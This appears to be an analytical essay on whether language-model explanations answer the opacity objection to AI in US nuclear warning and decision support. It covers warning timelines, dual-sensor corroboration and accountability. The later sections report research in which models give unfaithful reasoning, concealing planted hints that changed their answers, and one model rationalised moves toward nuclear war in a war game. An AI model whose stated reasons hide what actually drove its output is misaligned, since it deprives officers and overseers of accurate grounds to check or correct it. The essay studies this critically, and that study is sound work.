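# Whether AI-Generated Explanations Answer the Opacity Objection to AI in Nuclear Decision Support

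## Nuclear warning, decision support and the explanations a model can give

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to detect attack and direct its nuclear forces. Officers judge whether sensor reports show a real attack and pass this judgement, called the warning assessment, up the chain of command. Computers have helped with these assessments since the 1950s. They are part of decision support, which covers any system that gathers, combines and presents information or options to the people who decide.

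Armed forces are now considering much more capable AI for the same work. Critics repeatedly object that such systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can tell how they get from input to output. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, complicate this objection because they write out reasons for their answers in ordinary prose. Some people think these reasons answer the objection. Whether they do depends partly on how nuclear warning works, minute by minute, and partly on what sort of thing a model's written reasons are.

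### From a heat signal to the president

The American system is the natural example because it is the best documented, but other states' systems differ. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a much simpler Chinese system with no Cold War hardware to work around, and Indian and Pakistani systems that concentrate control near the political centre.

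American infrared satellites, chiefly those of the Space-Based Infrared System, detect the heat of a rising missile's exhaust plume. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, expects them to give the first indication of a ballistic missile attack. The plume lasts only while the motor burns, for the first few minutes of flight, and the warheads coast after that.

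Radar comes second because its beams travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a ground radar cannot detect a distant missile until the missile has climbed above the radar's horizon. At a distance of 3,000 km along the ground, that means a height of roughly 780 km, which an intercontinental missile takes several minutes to reach. The American radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain cover the polar routes, and two more, on Cape Cod and in California, scan for missiles from submarines off the coasts. Hays points out that the United States has given up its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves it more exposed to missiles on southern trajectories.

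The sensor data flow to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Software compares the data with preset thresholds, such as those for the strength of a heat signature or the shape of a trajectory, and raises an alert when the data cross one. Senior officials then review the data and check the alert against other sources.

The process that follows is roughly a series of conference calls, which Hays divides into three levels. The early conferences assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference also considers how to respond, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and US Strategic Command take part over secure lines, and each call follows a script. A president who decides to strike proves his identity with codes from a card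 he keeps with him or nearby, and chooses from options that planners have prepared.

Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. All the stages described above must fit within that time. How long each stage takes depends on the missile's trajectory and which radars are near it, so any timetable is only illustrative. For example, if the warning time starts with the first infrared report and radar confirmation comes eight minutes later, a 15-minute warning leaves seven minutes for the conferences, the president's decision and the transmission of orders, and a 30-minute warning leaves 22. Until the radar confirmation, officers have only the satellite data and whatever intelligence they already had.

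The deadline binds only if the president intends to act before the warheads land, and Washington deliberately keeps its intentions vague. Hays lists three options, which are launching once warning is unambiguous, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack before replying. He says that American plans contain elements of all three. An AI system that clarifies the situation early looks most attractive to a government that wants the option of launching before the warheads land, because it cannot wait as long for better evidence as one firmly committed to riding out the attack.

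### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

American practice requires corroboration from two independent kinds of sensor, a rule called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so something that causes a false alarm in one will usually not cause one in the other. For example, sunlight glinting off clouds set off a Soviet false alarm in 1983, but it returns no radar echo.

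The arithmetic behind the rule is short. Say that on a given night the satellites have a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting an attack that is not happening, and that the radars have the same chance. If the two errors have nothing to do with each other, the chance of both on the same night is the product:

P(both wrong) = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The benefit depends entirely on the two errors being independent. If one cause can produce both, a false satellite report makes a false radar report likely too, and the combined chance rises back towards one in a thousand. The shared cause can also lie outside the sensors. In 1979 a training tape showed a simulated attack to warning staff at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command. Officials convened a threat assessment conference, but the response went no further.

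Published accounts differ on how strictly the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Both are probably right about different moments, with people starting to make calls when one sensor detects a threat but waiting to reach a firm judgement until a second confirms it. This is a guess, because the procedures are classified.

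AI software that reads the satellite data and produces a conclusion does not satisfy the rule, because it only gives a second reading of the first sensor. Even an excellent reading shares every fault in the underlying data and does not supply the missing radar track.

### What machines do in the warning chain today

Hays traces automation in nuclear warning from SAGE, a 1950s air defence network that used large computers to process radar data, through the first missile warning radars, whose signal processing filtered out clutter, to the infrared satellites of the 1970s, which recognized missile plumes automatically. Saltini and colleagues list the automated systems in use today. One set of algorithms, in the military's Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, combines raw sensor feeds and characterizes possible threats. Other software tracks the readiness of nuclear forces, lays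 out options for leaders, or composes the coded launch message once a human has decided.

Most nuclear warning software is rule-based and checks whether a reading crosses a threshold that an engineer set. Some newer components learn from data but do narrow tasks. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) mentions software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. She also describes a possible system that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. She calls existing warning systems semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data.

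An officer who works with a threshold can find out what it is. A narrow classifier is harder to interpret, but its task is small enough to test against recorded tracks. Neither produces an argument. Systems that do are new, and it's not easy to establish how close they have come to being used in nuclear warning.

### Where AI integration stands in late 2026

The official statements are consistent, if rather general. In October 2024 US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) said that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". General Anthony Cotton, who led the command at the time, promised that AI would enhance decisions but never make them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. His written posture statement to the Senate in March 2025 was the first to include a section on nuclear command, control and communications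 (NC3) and AI, according to Saltini and colleagues. Cotton wrote that the command will use AI to speed up human decision-making, and that a human will stay in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". This pledge is broader than most because "informing" covers warning assessments, which inform the president's decision but play no part in executing it.

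In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (quoted in Hays). The safeguards it lists are the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential order requires positive human action. According to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing or executing a nuclear launch. Neither the policy nor the agreement covers warning assessment, so giving an officer a model's assessment that an attack is likely would not breach either of them.

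The most concrete official document is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a solicitation to industry that closes on 24 September 2026. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, wants software that fuses satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software must display data within five seconds of their arrival, though the unit would prefer two. Alerts must carry confidence scores and suit workflows that have an analyst in the loop, have a human only supervising, or are fully automated. Outputs must also feature "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". This requirement bears directly on explanation, but it does not define transparent reasoning. The unit's suggested technologies include computer vision, predictive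 analytics and knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), so a winning product need not contain a language model.

The solicitation covers space and missile threats in general, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) treats the plan as a matter of wartime missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Agahi cites the same plan in a discussion of nuclear early warning. That connection is her inference, though a reasonable one, because most NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, and a tool bought for conventional missions could end up supporting nuclear ones.

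Analysts disagree about how far AI integration has gone. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. Their evidence is Cotton's posture statement and agreements between AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI let cleared researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia test its reasoning models, and Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model in the nuclear domain. This shows interest and access, but it is weak support for a claim about warning centres, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and the projects concerned research and risk evaluation.

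Isabelle Williams makes a similar claim in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026. She writes that AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, and lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. But she acknowledges that many of these uses have so far appeared in conventional wars.

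Scharre and Depp (2026) said nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon when they were asked in June to revisit their article on AI and nuclear stability from two years earlier. They said work continues in some areas, such as the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department has turned its attention to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. Hays wrote in January that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* covered a 2025 panel where Air Force and Space Force officers were still discussing how AI could help, for example with intelligence processing and maintenance.

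The less alarming reading fits the public record better. No official statement cited here places a language model in the American warning chain, though any such use would be secret. The record does show that the military wants AI-assisted warning data within seconds, with reasons attached.

Hays also recommends that designers build for explainability, with transparent logic paths and sequential steps that people can easily follow. Step-by-step prose from a language model appears to meet this recommendation, so it matters how the model produces that prose.

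### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large arithmetic function with billions of adjustable numbers inside it, that engineers train to predict text. Software first chops the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the slightly longer text. A whole answer is this step repeated hundreds or thousands of times. In symbols, the probability of a text of *n* tokens is

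P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Images and other data can enter the same process once a further component has turned them into lists of numbers that the network can handle. After the basic training, developers adjust the network again. They reward answers that people rate highly and, for problems with a checkable solution, answers that turn out to be correct.

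A language model computes each token of its text through billions of multiplications, none of which is labelled with what it represents. The model produces an explanation such as "because the plume matches a known missile" in the same way as any other text. The explanation may describe what drove the answer, or it may only be the kind of text that tends to follow such an answer.

Unless someone has attached a separate statistical module, a model generates a percentage such as "80%" the same way as the rest of its text, as a few more tokens. In fields with plenty of recorded outcomes, training can make these figures quite dependable, so that about four in five of the events a model rates at 80% do happen. Nobody can check the figures against real nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none, so exercises and simulations would have to be used instead.

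Each token that a model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. Text can therefore affect the model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer.

### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, American infrared satellites report three launches from an adversary's territory during a serious crisis. The nearest suitable radar cannot confirm or rule them out for several minutes. A language model in the command centre processes the satellite data and recent intelligence reports and, within seconds, displays "attack likely, 80%" on the duty officer's screen. It gives three reasons: the plume signature matches that of an intercontinental missile, the heading points towards the United States, and the adversary has raised the alert state of its nuclear forces.

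The officer has to decide what warning assessment to pass up before any radar data are available. The first two reasons both rely on satellite data, so a fault in that data could produce both. The third comes from a separate source, but it concerns the adversary's posture over the past days. It makes an attack more believable but is not evidence of a launch. The officer therefore has evidence of a launch from only one type of sensor, which does not meet the standard of dual phenomenology.

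The three reasons could have reached the screen in several different ways.

They might be the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem in steps before answering. In that case the officer would probably see much more than three lines. The model might write several pages in which it raises the possibility of a space launch or a missile test, drops it, and returns to the heading before arriving at 80%.

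The reasons might be a post-hoc explanation, which the model writes after giving its answer, either because its instructions call for one or because the officer has typed "why?". In that case, the 80% was on the screen before the model wrote anything about plumes.

A third possibility is a summary of the model's reasoning. The same model or a second one condenses several pages into something a busy person can read. Commercial AI services often show users such a summary instead of the raw text. The officer then depends on both the original reasoning and the summary, which may leave out a doubt that took up half a page of the original.

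The last form is an answer with cited evidence, in which each reason has a pointer to the record behind it, such as an infrared frame, a computed track or the intelligence report from Tuesday. This form comes closest to the "data provenance" in the Defense Innovation Unit's requirements. The officer can open and examine these records, which the model did not write. But it remains uncertain whether the records led the model to 80%, because a program can also look up supporting records after producing its answer.

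All four count loosely as model-generated explanations, and people switch between them in conversation without noticing. Except for the pointers, an officer couldn't tell them apart by their wording on the screen either. The same three lines about plume, heading and alert state could be an extract from a chain of thought, a reply to "why?" or a summary of pages that the officer will never see.

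## The opacity objection and what would answer it

The officer in the invented case wants to know whether to believe the 80%. Critics who object to the opacity of AI doubt that any officer could know. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) lists opacity as one of four limitations of advanced AI, along with unreliability, exposure to cyberattack and misalignment with human values. Apart from some limited aspects, she writes, "we cannot understand how a model goes from the input to the output". This makes the output harder to verify, especially when a nuclear decision must be made within minutes. Verification is harder still because these models tend to hallucinate, or produce confident but unsupported output, and so may report a missile that is not there.

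Saltini does not set the argument out in premises, but it has roughly this form:

1. An officer should give weight to an assessment only if the officer can judge whether it is sound in this case.
2. Judging its soundness requires access to the reasons behind it.
3. Large AI models do not give that access.

It follows that officers should not give weight to the assessments of large AI models. Anyone who wants such models in the warning chain has to reject at least one of the three premises.

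Few people dispute that officers should be able to judge a machine's output. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, which deals with non-nuclear command systems, concludes that personnel must keep the skills and experience to challenge such output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) imagines the alternative, in which software runs the whole chain from the first sensor reading to a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. A human is still in the loop, as official policy requires, but has only the software's information to go on.

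The critics differ over how much opacity rules out. Saltini thinks current deep-learning models are unfit for the nuclear domain, though she sees benefits in using AI for narrow functions with backup systems and human oversight. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) makes the milder claim that opacity undermines trust and makes AI less useful where the stakes are high. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, calls even the most advanced models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He explicitly includes reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, but does not explain why the written working does not help. At a minimum, he wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

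Lin goes further than the others, arguing that machine learning systems will never be able to explain their conclusions without the help of other techniques, because they find correlations and correlation is not causation. This confuses what causes events in the world with what caused the system's output. Correlations are a poor guide to the causes of events, but a purely correlational system can still be completely transparent about how it produced its output. A formula that multiplies three sensor readings by three published weights does not represent causes, yet anyone with a calculator can see why it gave its answer. Lin's stronger point is that the knowledge in a large model is spread over a vast number of parameters, which a person generally cannot turn into comprehensible rules by examining them.

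### The reply that models now give their reasons

An obvious reply is that critics are describing an older kind of AI. If an officer asks a current language model why it put the chance of attack at 80%, it will produce a paragraph about plumes, headings and alert states, and it will also answer follow-up questions. On this view, officers do have access to the model's reasons, so the premise that large models do not give that access is false.

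A version of this idea already appears in nuclear policy writing. Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a technical primer for attendees of a workshop at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Its glossary describes chain-of-thought reasoning as "making the AI's thinking process more transparent and verifiable". The online notes *Reasoning Models and Extended Thinking* state more bluntly that reasoning models "show their work, supporting auditability".

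This glossary definition assumes that the written steps are the steps the system used, which is the point in dispute. Elsewhere in the primer, Mishra and Reiner write that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They say this about deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. When an engineer prints out a rule from such a system, the printed rule is the one the computer executes, but a chain of thought is not guaranteed to show how the system reached its answer. They also list "truly trustworthy reasoning" among the technical problems that remain difficult for military use, so they do not seem to think that written steps have solved it.

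Part of the trouble is that "reasons" can mean either whatever produced an answer or considerations that support it. A flat-earther's pamphlet gives many considerations in favor of a flat earth without revealing why its author came to believe in one. The critics say that nobody can see what produced a model's output, while the text on the officer's screen gives considerations that support the output. The reply works only if that text also reports what produced the output, or if there is some argument that supporting considerations are enough.

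AI researchers have defended the reply more fully than anyone in nuclear policy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if an observer can learn the model's decision criteria from it, and so better predict what the model will do with related inputs. In the invented case, an explanation that cites the missiles' heading should let a tester predict that the 80% will fall if the heading points out to sea. The study found that self-explanations from 18 leading models often reflected the models' criteria, though with significant room for improvement. They also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This comparison matters because an outsider can always invent a plausible explanation for an answer. If a model's own explanation improves predictions more than an outsider's,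 it probably contains some information about that particular model.

This is evidence for the reply, and critics who treat all such explanations as decoration should take it seriously. But "often" is modest assurance for a warning centre, and the study measures success by better prediction across many questions, while the duty officer faces only one.

Little nuclear-policy work seems to have addressed faithfulness, meaning whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer, and none of the nuclear writers cited here tests for it. Saltini comes closest when she remarks in passing that a model in a war-game simulation was "rationalising" its move towards nuclear conflict by claiming to want peace. The AI literature has a matching gap. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that unfaithful reasoning can lead users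 to overestimate how interpretable a model is, but takes its high-stakes examples from law, medicine and finance. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) summarizes a workshop whose attendees knew of no process or metrics at all for assessing proposals to expand AI in NC3.

### What people want transparency for

People may want transparency in a warning system for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

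The duty officer wants to check whether a single assessment, tonight's 80% figure, is sound given these three launches. The officer has minutes and needs something specific to the case.

The commander who decides whether to install the system wants to know when to trust it. For example, it may do well on single launches from known missile fields but badly on launches from the sea. Testers can learn this over months, before any attack, and they may learn it better by running thousands of simulated cases than by reading explanations.

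Engineers and security staff want to find faults and tampering. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a satellite-image classifier that misclassifies a military installation as harmless infrastructure, and asks whether anyone can determine what caused the error. An accurate account of what the classifier responded to would help them a great deal, even if it took a week to produce and only a specialist could read it.

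These purposes can differ widely, as in the false alarm of 1979, when a training tape showed NORAD a simulated attack. Lin argues that an AI system that integrated all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would. Such a system could have explained itself perfectly, citing the number of missiles and their tracks in statements that matched both the data and the computation, while the officer was still looking at data from a training tape. Catching the mistake required someone to look outside the sensor data, and a record of where the data had entered the system would have helped more than any account of how the software interpreted them.

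### Holding someone accountable

The remaining purpose is accountability, which concerns who answers for an assessment and how. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), an essay on explanation in language models, distinguishes the role of explanations in understanding from their moral and institutional functions, such as letting people contest a decision and hold someone to account for it. An explanation could serve one of these purposes without serving the other.

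American policy makes people accountable for AI. In his 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, General Cotton promised that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". The Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also require AI to be "traceable". Under this principle, the relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, and its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be open to audit. The defence-journal article *AI In The Line Of Fire* similarly says that nuclear decisions need a predictable and traceable approach.

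Much of what the department means by traceability is record-keeping. In the invented case, a good log would record which version of the model was running, which infrared frames and intelligence reports it received, when the 80% appeared, who saw it and what they did next. It would also store the three reasons as text displayed at a certain time. None of this requires the reasons to be faithful. An inquiry could use such a log to reconstruct events after a false alarm, and the military could keep one even for a completely opaque system.

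The log cannot supply the officer's own reasons for an assessment. Suppose a general on the conference call asks why the officer thinks an attack is likely. "The system gave it 80%" is true, but it only reports the system's output. "Three plumes match an intercontinental missile and all are heading this way, though we have no radar yet" is an answer the officer can defend, because the officer can check the frames and tracks and adopt the reasons as his or her own. The general can also challenge it, by asking about cloud glint or pointing out that both facts come from the same satellites.

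The reasons an officer adopts in this way need not be the ones that produced the model's figure. Whether the plumes match does not depend on what happened inside the network. This is the most promising route for defenders of model-generated explanations, because it treats the text as a set of claims to check, regardless of their origin. But the officer's confidence then has to come from the plumes and the tracks. If unknown factors produced the 80%, the officer cannot say what the figure adds to the evidence already in hand, and counting it as a further reason may mean counting the same satellite data twice.

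Accountability may also exist in name only, because an officer who has seven minutes and a persuasive paragraph could sign for an assessment he or she had no real chance to judge. It would be fairer to hold the people who approved the system accountable for the decision to rely on it. They can justify that decision with test results and documentation, without explaining any particular output. But somebody has to decide beforehand who is accountable.

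### Whether a proven record would be enough

Even if the critics are right that nobody can see a model's reasons, officers may not need to, since people rely on many things they cannot explain. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without a settled account of why it stabilizes mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked, and London thinks that careful testing of accuracy can likewise justify using an opaque diagnostic system.

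Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma put the idea in more general terms in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They hold that a person can be justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm reliably produces correct results. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, checks that small changes do not upset the results, the algorithm's record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They do not think this settles whether a doctor should act on the result, a decision that raises its own ethical questions.

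If this view is right, an officer could judge an assessment sound without seeing any reasons for it, and the opacity objection would fail even if models remain black boxes. The approach also has supporters in defence. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues that the Pentagon should score models statistically against the conditions of a particular mission and accredit them only for specific uses.

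Saltini and Pan apply the argument to NC3 itself, though they also complain of opacity. Their model is the regulation of civil nuclear power. By 1986 the American regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. They suggest that states agree on a similar target for accidental launch, such as a risk below 1 in 10,000,000 per year, with each state deciding how to meet it.

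Nobody could demonstrate such a figure by watching a system run. If the yearly chance of failure is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5%, the usual standard for ruling out a failure rate, when *n* is about 3/*p*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000,000, the system would have to run for about 30 million years without a failure.

Saltini and Pan therefore propose to build the figure up from parts, using the event trees of reactor safety. An analyst starts with a mishap, such as a hallucinated missile, and multiplies its frequency by the chance that each safeguard in turn fails to catch it. With invented numbers, say that a hallucinated threat appears once in ten years, that automatic cross-checks miss one in 100, and that the humans who double-check the source data also miss one in 100:

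0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

This is 1 in 100,000, or a hundred times worse than the target. The risk also depends on how people react to explanations. If convincing arguments for the model's hallucinations cause the humans to miss one in five, the risk rises to 1 in 5,000. So a government that relied entirely on measured reliability would still have to find out how explanations affect their readers.

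The larger difficulty is the lack of a track record. Doctors learned from enormous numbers of patients that aspirin works, but no state has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so no warning system, officer or model has been tested on one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the related point that no training data exist for fighting nuclear wars. Simulations help, but they contain only the attacks their designers thought of, and Shanahan writes that no current modelling or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole enterprise during a real crisis.

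Testing is still useful. Satellites regularly observe space launches and missile tests, so a model could build up a track record of identifying missile types from their plumes. The many nights when nothing happens also show how often a system raises a false alarm. But no record covers the step from "three missiles have launched" to "this is an attack". Lin makes much the same distinction when he says that AI is less risky where people can compare its output with a clear ground truth, and that it is poorly suited to judging intent.

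Human officers have no record on real attacks either, as a supporter of the reliability view could point out. But current practice relies on two kinds of sensor and a conference of people who can question one another, rather than on trust in an officer's score. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find the risks impossible to quantify with confidence. Without a record to go on, the officer has to rely on the reasons for this particular assessment, at least for the part that matters most.

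### Wood's case against explanations on the battlefield

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) gives the most detailed argument that militaries overrate explanations. Wood notes that both the Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross treat explainability as a relevant factor in developing and using military AI. He thinks it matters mainly to designers and troubleshooters, because people who use a system in combat need to predict what it will do, and they can often do that without knowing why.

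His best illustration is his dog, Buddy. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing, and the kind that means there is definitely food is a bit faster and more frantic than the kind that means there might be. That explanation is only useful to someone who already knows the dog, since a stranger would have to ask "faster than what?" Wood wants soldiers to become handlers of AI systems in the same way, by training alongside one system until they know its habits.

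Wood also sees dangers in explanations themselves. A short explanation will leave out subtle factors that contributed to the output, while a full one takes too long to read in combat and may be understandable only to a computer scientist. Other explanations are bad, and Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which an image classifier produced nearly the same heat map as evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky and as evidence that it showed a flute. Commanders may also treat explainability as a requirement they have met, and then give the system to people who barely know it.

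Wood points to the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. He blames the disaster on poor teamwork between people, machines and other units, and says better communication could have prevented it without any explanation of the ship's software.

Much of this applies to nuclear warning, particularly the point about length, but Wood's central remedy applies less well. He assumes that responsible developers will test a system in a large variety of combat situations, and that handlers will learn from long experience when it misbehaves. A duty officer can become familiar with a model through drills and false alarms, but will never have seen how it performs in a real attack. Wood also assumes that designers will set weapons to avoid striking the wrong target, even if they miss some right ones. That is sensible for a weapon that picks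 targets, but a government that wants the option of launching before incoming warheads land will regard a missed attack, like a false alarm, as a catastrophe. Designers of nuclear warning systems therefore cannot simply set them to give no warning when the evidence is uncertain.

Wood's argument therefore weakens the demand for explanations in many military systems, but not for warning assessments, where familiarity and testing are more limited. His worries about bad explanations are also more pressing there, because the officer has less experience to correct them with.

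### Four conditions for the reply

Four conditions seem necessary if a model-generated explanation is to answer the opacity objection for an officer who has to judge one assessment during an alert.

**The explanation must be faithful.** The plume, the heading and the alert state must really have contributed to the 80%. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) offer a usable definition, which measures unfaithfulness as the difference between the concepts an explanation implies were influential and those that actually were. It is hard to establish what influenced a model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may itself alter the decision, and that the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input.

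**The explanation omits nothing decisive.** Matton and colleagues' comparison can reveal factors that the explanation names but the model did not use, and also factors that the model used but the explanation leaves out. Omissions need their own condition because they can mislead an officer even when every sentence in the explanation is true. No explanation can list everything, so the test has to be whether a missing factor would have changed what the officer does. Suppose that in the invented case the model also relied on an unconfirmed report that the adversary's leaders had gone to a bunker, and that without this report the figure would have been 30%. An officer who reads only about plumes, headings and alert states would not know that the assessment depends on an unconfirmed report.

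**The officer must have time to check the explanation.** Lin counts an AI application as less risky if people have adequate time to review its output. In the illustrative 15-minute warning, everyone involved had to share the seven minutes left after radar confirmation, so the officer would have even less. The officer might have time to check a reason that points to one infrared frame, but probably not one that rests on the adversary's behaviour over several days, unless analysts have already examined that behaviour.

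**The explanation improves the officer's judgement.** It should lead officers to accept more of the correct assessments and reject more of the wrong ones. Explanations that merely persuade will raise acceptance of both. In a hypothetical exercise with 100 alerts, half of them genuine, officers without explanations accept 40 of the genuine alerts and 20 of the false ones, and so judge 70 alerts correctly. With explanations, they accept 48 of the genuine alerts and 40 of the false ones, and so judge only 58 correctly.

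## Whether stated reasoning is the reasoning that produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and nobody can tell whether it does just by reading it, however sensible it sounds. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on natural language processing, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which people often confuse with it. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, even if it is unfaithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all.

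An explanation is accurate if its statements about the world are true, and it can be accurate and convincing without being faithful. Suppose that in the invented case a senior analyst has attached a note to one of the intelligence reports, giving the opinion that an attack is likely. The model processes the note with the other inputs, arrives at 80%, and displays its three reasons about the plume, the heading and the alert state, all of which are true. But when testers rerun the model without the note, the figure drops to 35%, so the note affected the figure even though it isn't among the stated reasons. When they restore the note and turn the missiles' heading out to sea, the figure stays at 80%, so the heading had no effect.

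An officer could confirm all three reasons and still mistake the 80% for a reading of satellite data, when it is mostly one analyst's opinion. If that analyst also joins the conference call, the same opinion will count twice.

An explanation can also be faithful and inaccurate. If the model mistakes a space rocket's plume for an intercontinental missile's, and the mistake raises the figure, then "the plume matches a missile" is false but is still the reason the figure rose. Officers should prefer this kind of error, because someone can catch it by checking the infrared frame.

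Jacovi and Goldberg think that humans should not judge how faithful a model's explanations are, since people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanations. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine software that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted words, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the software works. So an explanation could improve an officer's judgement and still be unfaithful.

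They also expect that no explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because any readable explanation is an approximation that loses information. They would rather ask how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or kind of input. For a warning centre, this means measuring faithfulness on warning cases, since exam questions are a weak substitute.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into four requirements. The written steps must matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning, which rules out steps that only justify an answer reached in another way. The steps must disclose every critical cause, and they should be logically sound. Soundness fits poorly with the other requirements, because an explanation that accurately shows a model's faulty reasoning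 gives the officer grounds to reject the answer. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required.

The same paper estimates how often researchers assume that written reasoning is faithful. Of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025, 217 relied on the written reasoning as an account of the model's computation, either in their methods or in an argument for safety. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o, a language model, classified the papers from excerpts.

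### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers usually cannot observe what produced a model's answer, so they supply a cause themselves. They plant a hint in the question and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
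2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to exactly the hinted option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, a second language model reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint as something the answer depended on.

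The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Young used 498 questions, 300 from a general test covering 57 subjects and 198 from a set of graduate-level science problems. Young tested six kinds of hint. Besides the professor's opinion, the model might see a claim that it had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, a tag that looked like an answer key, a remark about what the automatic grader expected, or an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. The sixth moved the target answer to the top of the list without adding any text. It rarely worked, and Young left it out of the main results. The other five changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases.

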